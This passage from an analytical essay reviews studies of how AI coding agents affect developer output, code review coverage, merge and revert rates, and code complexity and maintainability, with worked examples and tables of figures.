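Maintenance grew at about the same rate as everything else, so it doesn't explain the rise. Part of the growth in features and fixes may come from AI writing clearer titles, which leave fewer pull requests unclassified. Bug fixes would rise from about 14% of a developer's pull requests to 20%, but without the company's list of reported bugs, nobody can tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

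The last check covered working hours. Developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers attribute at most a fifth of the total gain to extra days, because pull requests per active day also rose, from 1.4 to 2.5. They call this an upper limit because every additional pull request leaves a timestamp, which makes people look busier. But the records can also miss work, such as an evening spent reading an agent's code without saving or writing anything.

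These checks make it unlikely that developers met the target mainly by gaming it, but none of them measures the new code's value.

### Newer code and larger bills

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (the stores that hold each project's code) created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups was unlikely to be due to chance. It fits the METR trial of early 2025, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI on large, mature projects.

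The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause. The number of repositories at the company roughly doubled during the study, which gave its developers plenty of new code to work on. A bank whose engineers mostly maintain a twenty-year-old system should expect a result closer to the lower figure, at least with the agents of that time.

Seniority made less difference among engineers. Gains were 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the more senior "staff" grade, and the researchers found no significant differences between these grades. Managers gained most, at 86%, apparently because agents let people who had written little code contribute again.

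Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly Claude Code spending per developer who opened pull requests rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.7 times their earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to about $19.

The rise in spending looks steeper than it was because the figures leave out Cursor, which many developers were still using in July 2025, the first month of Claude Code records. The company had dropped Cursor by April 2026. The $856 figure is more useful. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month in pay and overheads, the $856 adds about 6%, which even a modest real gain in productivity would cover. That figure doesn't include the time colleagues spent on review.

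### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. There were therefore about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

Reviewers didn't read twice as much, because the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which someone approves a change without commenting, stayed at about half.

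These percentages don't show how the actual amount of reviewing changed. The table applies them to an imaginary company that starts with 1,000 pull requests a month and 100 reviewers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewers | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 10 | about 21 |
| With written comments from a person | 390 | about 650 |
| Silently approved | 500 | about 1,460 |
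| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | about 990 |
| Commented reviews per reviewer | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Silent approvals per reviewer | 5 | 9.7 |

People in this example comment on two thirds more pull requests than before, so careful review hasn't collapsed. Each reviewer does about as much of it as they used to, and the additional work is almost all approvals. The records for individual reviewers in He et al. show the same pattern. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. In the example, the number of changes that no person looked at grew ninefold.

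Approving a pull request without comment isn't always careless. The reviewer may have read a small, correct change closely and had nothing to add, or an automated reviewer may have already pointed out the obvious mistakes. But AI-written pull requests were larger than others, with a median of 66 lines against 41, and half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand.

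Review also took longer, as it did across the hundreds of firms that Chen and Stratton studied. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to finish after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments from people but no more rounds of revision, so reviewers seem to have spent the extra time understanding the code or discussing it. The pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written might also have been harder changes, which would explain some of the delay.

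The company's overall delays later shortened because it began sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval, so a smaller share waited for careful human review. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge, and this figure fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received written comments from a person, the figure was about 63 hours before the number of pull requests rose sharply. It peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

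### What stable merge and revert rates show

More code with less human review could easily have let more faults through. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, although their measures would catch only some kinds of fault.

AI-written pull requests were about as likely to merge as others. The company's overall merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat. These rates rule out the possibility that most of the new pull requests were bad work that the company rejected. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the merged code, because the company had changed how it decided what to accept. If reviewers used to send back a date filter that dropped the last day of the month, and now approve it without comment, the merge rate would rise while the software got worse.

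Revert rates are better evidence because they depend on what happens after merging. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Lax review probably didn't let through many changes that broke things immediately, because engineers would have had to revert a lot of them. With three times as many pull requests, though, even a slightly lower rate means more reverts in total.

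Most faults never lead to a revert, because developers usually write a fix on top of the faulty code. *ReDef* (2025), a study of 22 software projects, counted about 430,000 reverts among 3.37 million commits related to fixes, or roughly 13%. So a company's reverts could barely increase even if its faults increased a lot.

Reverts can also come long after a change. In *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), half of the reverts of handwritten patches came more than 60 days after the patch went in. At that pace, many reverts of changes from March and April 2026, the busiest months, would come after the records end.

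The delay can make a revert rate fall when nothing has improved. If developers revert 2% of changes exactly two months after merging them, and the company merges 1,000 changes in February and 1,400 in April, the 20 reverts of February's changes will equal 1.4% of the changes merged in April. The delay may matter less for agents' mistakes if they come to light sooner than mistakes in hand-written patches did in 2018.

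He and colleagues also checked whether authors later had to fix their AI-written changes. In the week after merging an AI-written change, an author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test would miss faults that a colleague fixed or that nobody noticed within that week.

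Some evidence suggests that lighter review does less harm than people fear. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) used data from Google's Chrome browser to repeat earlier research that had linked more review to fewer faults, and found that measures of review added little to predictions of where faults would appear. But those changes were made before coding agents, when the author had normally written the code and could be expected to understand it.

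The outcome also depends on how well automated reviewers replace people. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to public projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. With the best model of February 2026, a reviewer's five most serious comments on each change identified 47.7% of the bugs. By July, the best model reached 71.9%. Results were up to 25.5% worse on private code from a large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the system. Reviewers also did worse on larger changes.

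The records from the company with the doubling target stop in April 2026, so its automated reviewers probably performed closer to the February result than to the July one. They were also reading private code. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the same bugs a person would have caught, and a hurried reviewer might well have caught fewer. The sharp improvement in five months suggests that handing review to automated tools is less risky now than it was when this company did it.

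### Planning for review

He and colleagues caution that developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, that the company's conditions were unusually favourable, and that a study of one company can't show how much its training, budget or review policy contributed. They had no records of reported bugs or failures in the live system. They found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a slow one, such as code becoming harder to change each year.

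They advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as coding capacity. A company should set goals for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any goal for output. It should decide in advance which changes can be merged without a person's approval, and track the code that nobody reads any more. They also suggest giving developers several quarters to learn the tools before demanding results.

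To keep written comments on 39% of its pull requests, with each reviewer working at the old rate, the imaginary company would need about 310 reviewers instead of 150. Few companies would pay for that, so most will have to give some changes less attention. If they don't plan which ones, the decision will fall to tired reviewers.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 31% of reviewers had used, or seen their organisation use, extra people or hours for review, but only 11% ranked this among the two most helpful remedies. More than twice as many chose having authors check their own changes first. About 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI, while 13% felt it less often. One interviewee described needing to merge three pull requests a week. A manager who rewards merging but ignores reviewing will probably see the pattern that He and colleagues recorded.

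Developers could also meet a target for thorough reviews without reviewing thoroughly. He and colleagues count a review as substantive if it contains a comment written by a person, so a developer could meet that standard by typing "looks good". A company could get a better measure by picking a few merged changes each month, including some that only an automated reviewer had checked, and giving experienced engineers enough time to look for what the first review missed.

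## What happens to delegated code in review and after merging

Anyone can read the history of a public GitHub project, including who reviewed each change and what developers later did to the same code. Many researchers who study these histories start from AIDev, a dataset of more than 900,000 pull requests opened by coding agents. They have mostly asked whether people still review agents' changes and whether merged agent code causes more trouble later than human-written code.

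### Who reviews agents' changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users who like a project). About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from AI. The remaining 16% had a recorded review by a person.

Human review is probably less rare than that. Duma and colleagues could not tell a silent approval from no review, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. In addition, almost two thirds of the pull requests came from Codex, whose users may read a change in Codex itself before they open a pull request.

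In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, where the comparison is fairer, people left a trace on 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of other people's. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI, compared with under 2% of their comments on human changes. Duma and colleagues separate this "steering" from ordinary review, but the two can overlap. For example, a reviewer who tells an agent to fix a date filter because it drops 31 March has checked the filter.

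Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed the comprehension audits, also measured review in 2,135 public projects, mostly from AI developers. They counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review, even one without comments, so their rates are much higher. They separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, because people often use automation to run such accounts.

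| Merged changes, June 2026 | Number | Reviewed by another person, counting each change equally | Reviewed by another person, weighting projects by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces of AI | 9,697 | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Without traces of AI | 33,535 | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| From the 42 high-volume accounts | 7,781 | 19.8% | 43.9% |

The gap between the first two rows can vanish if researchers average across projects instead of pooling all the changes. Suppose one project has ten contributors, reviews 90% of both AI changes and others, and merges 100 AI changes and 900 others. A second project has one contributor, reviews 30% of both kinds, and merges 300 AI changes and 100 others. If researchers pool all the changes, people reviewed 45% of the AI ones and 84% of the others. If they average the two projects' review rates instead, weighting each by its number of contributors, the rate is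 84.5% for both kinds.

So the gap seems to come mostly from which projects use a lot of AI, not from reviewers letting AI changes through too easily. The unweighted figure is still important because it shows how much AI code was merged without a formal review by a second person. In June 2026, that was 29% of the merged changes with traces of AI.

The decline in human review is tied more to the high-volume accounts than to the AI label. Across all three groups, the share of merged changes that another person reviewed fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the 42 high-volume accounts, it was 77% in both periods. Those accounts' share of merged changes roughly tripled, and even in 2024 people reviewed only about half of their changes. Bodkin and colleagues didn't check how much of these accounts' work AI wrote, so some of it may be routine automated updates that never needed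 much review.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. For changes without traces of AI, the rate fell from about 4 comments per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026, and for AI changes it was 1.4. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention, but much of the fall comes from longer changes. Their totals give about 1.4 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of roughly a quarter rather than a half. Reviewed AI changes also got 1.1 comments each. Reviewers seem to write about the same number of comments on a change however long it is, which is worrying if longer changes contain more faults.

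### Lighter reviews with and without agents

If agents make reviewers complacent, reviews should get lighter mainly in projects where agents are active. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, tested this by comparing the habits of 669 developers in 103 AIDev projects before and after agent activity began, using 228 developers in projects without agent activity as a comparison group.

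After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more likely to end in approval, both in projects that used agents and in projects that didn't. Awan therefore attributes the change to a wider trend in software development. Developers who worked with agents did about as much coding as before and improved a little on all three measures of testing. Their pull request descriptions became 77% longer, the only large change that Awan links to agents.

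The descriptions are weaker evidence of extra care than they seem, since an agent can write them along with the code. Developers in the comparison group may also have used a chatbot or an agent that left no trace, or relied on AI reviewers, in which case AI could have contributed to the wider trend. Still, the result is a reason not to blame agents for every decline in review that follows their arrival. A before-and-after study of the 669 developers alone would have reached a wrong or far too confident conclusion.

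Agents' changes may need somewhat more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. He, Agarwal and colleagues found no extra rounds at the company with the doubling target. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a project's core developers, who do most of its work, reviewed agents' changes more intensively than occasional contributors, who were more likely to merge without running the automated checks. Developers accepted agents' contributions unmodified in 74.1% of cases.

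Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in 2025 that a 98% increase in merged pull requests came with 91% longer reviews. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) repeats these figures.

### Which changes projects accept and later undo

Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days. Its sample starts with the 33,596 agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues used and adds 4,027 from people. All date from December 2024 to July 2025.

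| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median lines changed | Followed by a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

The revert rate for Codex was about half the human rate, and the rate for Devin was somewhat higher than the human rate. The rates for the other three agents were too close to the human rate to distinguish from it. Kraishan concludes that which agent wrote the code matters more than whether an agent wrote it, and that treating "AI-generated code" as one category averages out the differences that maintainers care about.

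I would not use this table to choose an agent, because developers decided which jobs to give each one and Codex may have had easier work. The human changes all came from 810 projects that also had agents' changes, but at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes in the revert comparison came from projects outside that group, where developers may revert less in general.

The measure of reverts is also rough. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and looked for later commits to that file whose messages suggested a revert. If someone adds a date filter to the orders page and a colleague later reverts a new button colour in the same file, the method seems to count that against the filter. It also misses faults that developers fix without reverting anything, as they usually do.

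Merge rates also depend heavily on the sample. For Claude Code, the rate is 59% based on Kraishan's figures and 76% based on those in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which counted only closed pull requests in popular Python projects. An earlier study of 567 Claude Code pull requests found 84%. A low merge rate doesn't necessarily mean the code is bad, since developers may discard speculative attempts, but reviewing code that isn't merged can still take a lot of attention. Copilot had the lowest merge rate, and its pull requests with review records averaged 3.6 human reviews each, the most of any agent.

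Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that often cause security problems, such as a password written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The rate for Claude Code was higher, at 9.5%, but its typical change was also several times as long as people's or any other agent's, so there were more lines where a risky pattern could appear.

An agent's code can also seem to need less upkeep just because its changes are long. Kraishan measured upkeep as the number of follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, and Claude Code had by far the lowest figure. On this measure, three follow-up commits to a 495-line change give a score of 0.6, while three to a 52-line change give 5.8. Without the adjustment for length, Claude Code had only slightly fewer follow-up commits than people.

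Mazloomzadeh and colleagues measured faults more directly, by checking how often merged pull requests were associated with commits that introduced a bug. They compared 2,275 pull requests from agents with the same number from people. Agents did about as well as people or better, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. This result agrees with Kraishan's, but both studies used AIDev, so they aren't fully independent.

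### Complexity across a whole project

Studies of single changes can miss problems that build up slowly, so *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured whole projects. It used difference-in-differences to compare 806 projects that had started using the code editor Cursor by March 2025 with 1,380 similar ones that never adopted it. It dated each project's adoption to the first time someone saved a file of instructions for Cursor.

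*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used much the same method to study coding agents. It separated 401 projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used an AI code editor.

Both groups of researchers ran a program that reads code without executing it, warns of likely problems and scores the code's complexity. The score rises with every branch and nested condition that a reader has to follow.

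| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as the first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (could be chance) | +36% | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (could be chance) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (could be chance) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Cursor raised commits by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, but they then returned to about their old level, while the added warnings and complexity remained. Projects that adopted an agent as their first AI tool kept more of their gain in speed.

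He, Miller and colleagues also found that projects slow down as warnings and complexity accumulate, so Cursor may have offset part of its own benefit. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the gain. They think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects kept a gain in speed in months when someone was still editing the Cursor instructions, which supports that idea. If so, the average is a weaker guide to how Cursor affected developers who kept using it.

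More code brings more complexity, whoever writes it, so the 42% rise partly reflects growth in the code. When the researchers adjusted for the growth of each project's code, Cursor still raised complexity by about 9% but had no clear effect on warnings. Cursor therefore seems to have made the code a little harder to follow and given the projects more of it to maintain.

The results for agents are less certain, particularly for the 117 projects that already used an AI editor. Complexity in those projects was already significantly higher two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent can't have caused that early difference. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also had only 73 comparison projects for that group.

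When AI speeds up some developers' work, other people may have to do the upkeep. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by Xu and colleagues found that AI-assisted code needs more rework to meet a project's standards, and that experienced core developers do a disproportionate amount of it. If an occasional contributor gets a date filter from an agent in ten minutes and a maintainer spends an hour making it fit the project, the contributor's numbers look excellent because they leave out the maintainer's hour.

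Some rework happens before anyone else sees the code. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of code-editor records from 800 developers and found that those who used AI wrote much more code but also deleted significantly more. Developers may have been throwing away bad suggestions, or trying out more ideas because each took little effort. Most of the researchers work at JetBrains, which makes code editors.

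### Giving the code to another developer

A complexity score only estimates how hard code will be to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured this difficulty directly by asking developers to extend code that was new to them. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and took place mostly in late 2024.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application. About half used AI assistants, such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of the finished solutions at random and added another feature to it without AI.

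| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to add the next feature | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average quality score afterwards (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that AI had made the code harder to maintain, even though it had cut the median time for the first feature by about 31%.

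Random assignment in the second phase is a strength, because no other study here can rule out that AI was used on different projects or tasks. The first phase wasn't randomized, and developers used AI only if they liked working with it. But the group without AI had more advanced Java programmers, which should have made the AI group's code look worse, if anything.

The result on time is less reassuring than the medians alone, because the plausible range for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-written code to 38 minutes slower. On a task of about three hours, 38 extra minutes would be a substantial delay. The quality scores were much closer together. They come from a tool that looks for about 25 patterns known to make code hard to read. The tool is made by CodeScene, where Borg works.

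Developers who extended AI-written code made an already complicated section worse in 55% of solutions, compared with 31% for the other code. This is a small hint of the problem He, Miller and colleagues saw, but the same developers also simplified such sections more often and introduced fewer problems of another kind, so the overall scores hardly differed.

An experiment with one follow-up task also can't show what happens after fifty tasks. In the first phase, the participant who used AI most heavily added 10,788 lines, while nobody in the group without AI added more than 660. The 10,788-line submission got the second-highest quality score of that phase. Roughly 90% of its lines were comments, tests and a large style library, but a project that accepts such changes every week will soon have much more to maintain, even if every file is easy to read.

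### Why the results differ

Some of these results are compatible even though they seem to conflict. If agents write code that is as good per line as people's, and a team merges twice as much code, Kraishan's revert rate and the time Borg's participants need for one feature stay the same. The complexity of the whole project still goes up, as it would if the team had hired more people. Whether the new code justifies the added complexity depends on what it does, which none of these researchers measured.

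Most of the code studied is also old for this field. Borg's participants used assistants from late 2024, and the pull requests in Kraishan's study date from before August 2025. Agarwal and colleagues' records stop in November 2025. Bodkin and colleagues' records run to June 2026, but they cover review, not code quality. Nobody has published a comparable study of code from the much stronger agents of autumn 2026. I expect those agents to leave fewer obvious faults per change and developers to trust them with larger changes, so total upkeep could rise or fall.

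Undetected AI use makes agents and people look more alike than they are. Researchers recognise an agent by its account name, a label in the commit or the name of a branch, but developers can easily use an agent without leaving any of these traces. Suppose 12% of agents' changes and 8% of people's are faulty. If agents wrote half of the changes in the "human" group, that group's rate would be 10%, and the measured gap would shrink from four points to two. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, and call this a minimum. In projects run by AI developers, the true share must be far higher.

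Public projects also work differently from companies. A volunteer maintainer can ignore a stranger's pull request for months, while a company's reviewer may have a manager waiting for it. Neither revert rates at the company with the doubling target nor bug reports across Chen and Stratton's firms clearly increased, which is closer to Kraishan's result than to the findings on complexity. But these measures are also the most likely to miss damage that builds up slowly. Ninety days may be too short to discover that nobody can add a second date filter without breaking the first, though it is long enough to discover that a filter crashes the orders page.

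### Written instructions as a possible remedy

Teams might limit the added complexity with instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which can tell an agent which tests to run and which naming conventions to follow. To see whether such files are associated with fewer problems, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues returned to the projects that Agarwal and colleagues had studied and sorted them by whether anyone had committed one.

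Agents sped up development in projects both with and without instruction files, with 28% to 38% more commits. The two groups differed much more in code quality. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without instruction files and by 27% with them. Warnings also increased about 1.7 times as much without the files.

The files may not have caused the result. A team that writes down its coding standards probably also tests more and reviews more carefully, and the teams with files may have been using better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mention both possibilities and present the result as a hypothesis to test. In a separate sample of company projects, they found that developers had never changed 74% of such files after first saving them. That could mean that a short file is enough and rarely needs changes, or that having a file is mainly a sign of a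 careful team.

The first version of the file takes maybe an hour to write, so a team doesn't need strong evidence before trying it. The team would need much better evidence to justify reviewing agents' changes less carefully because the file exists.
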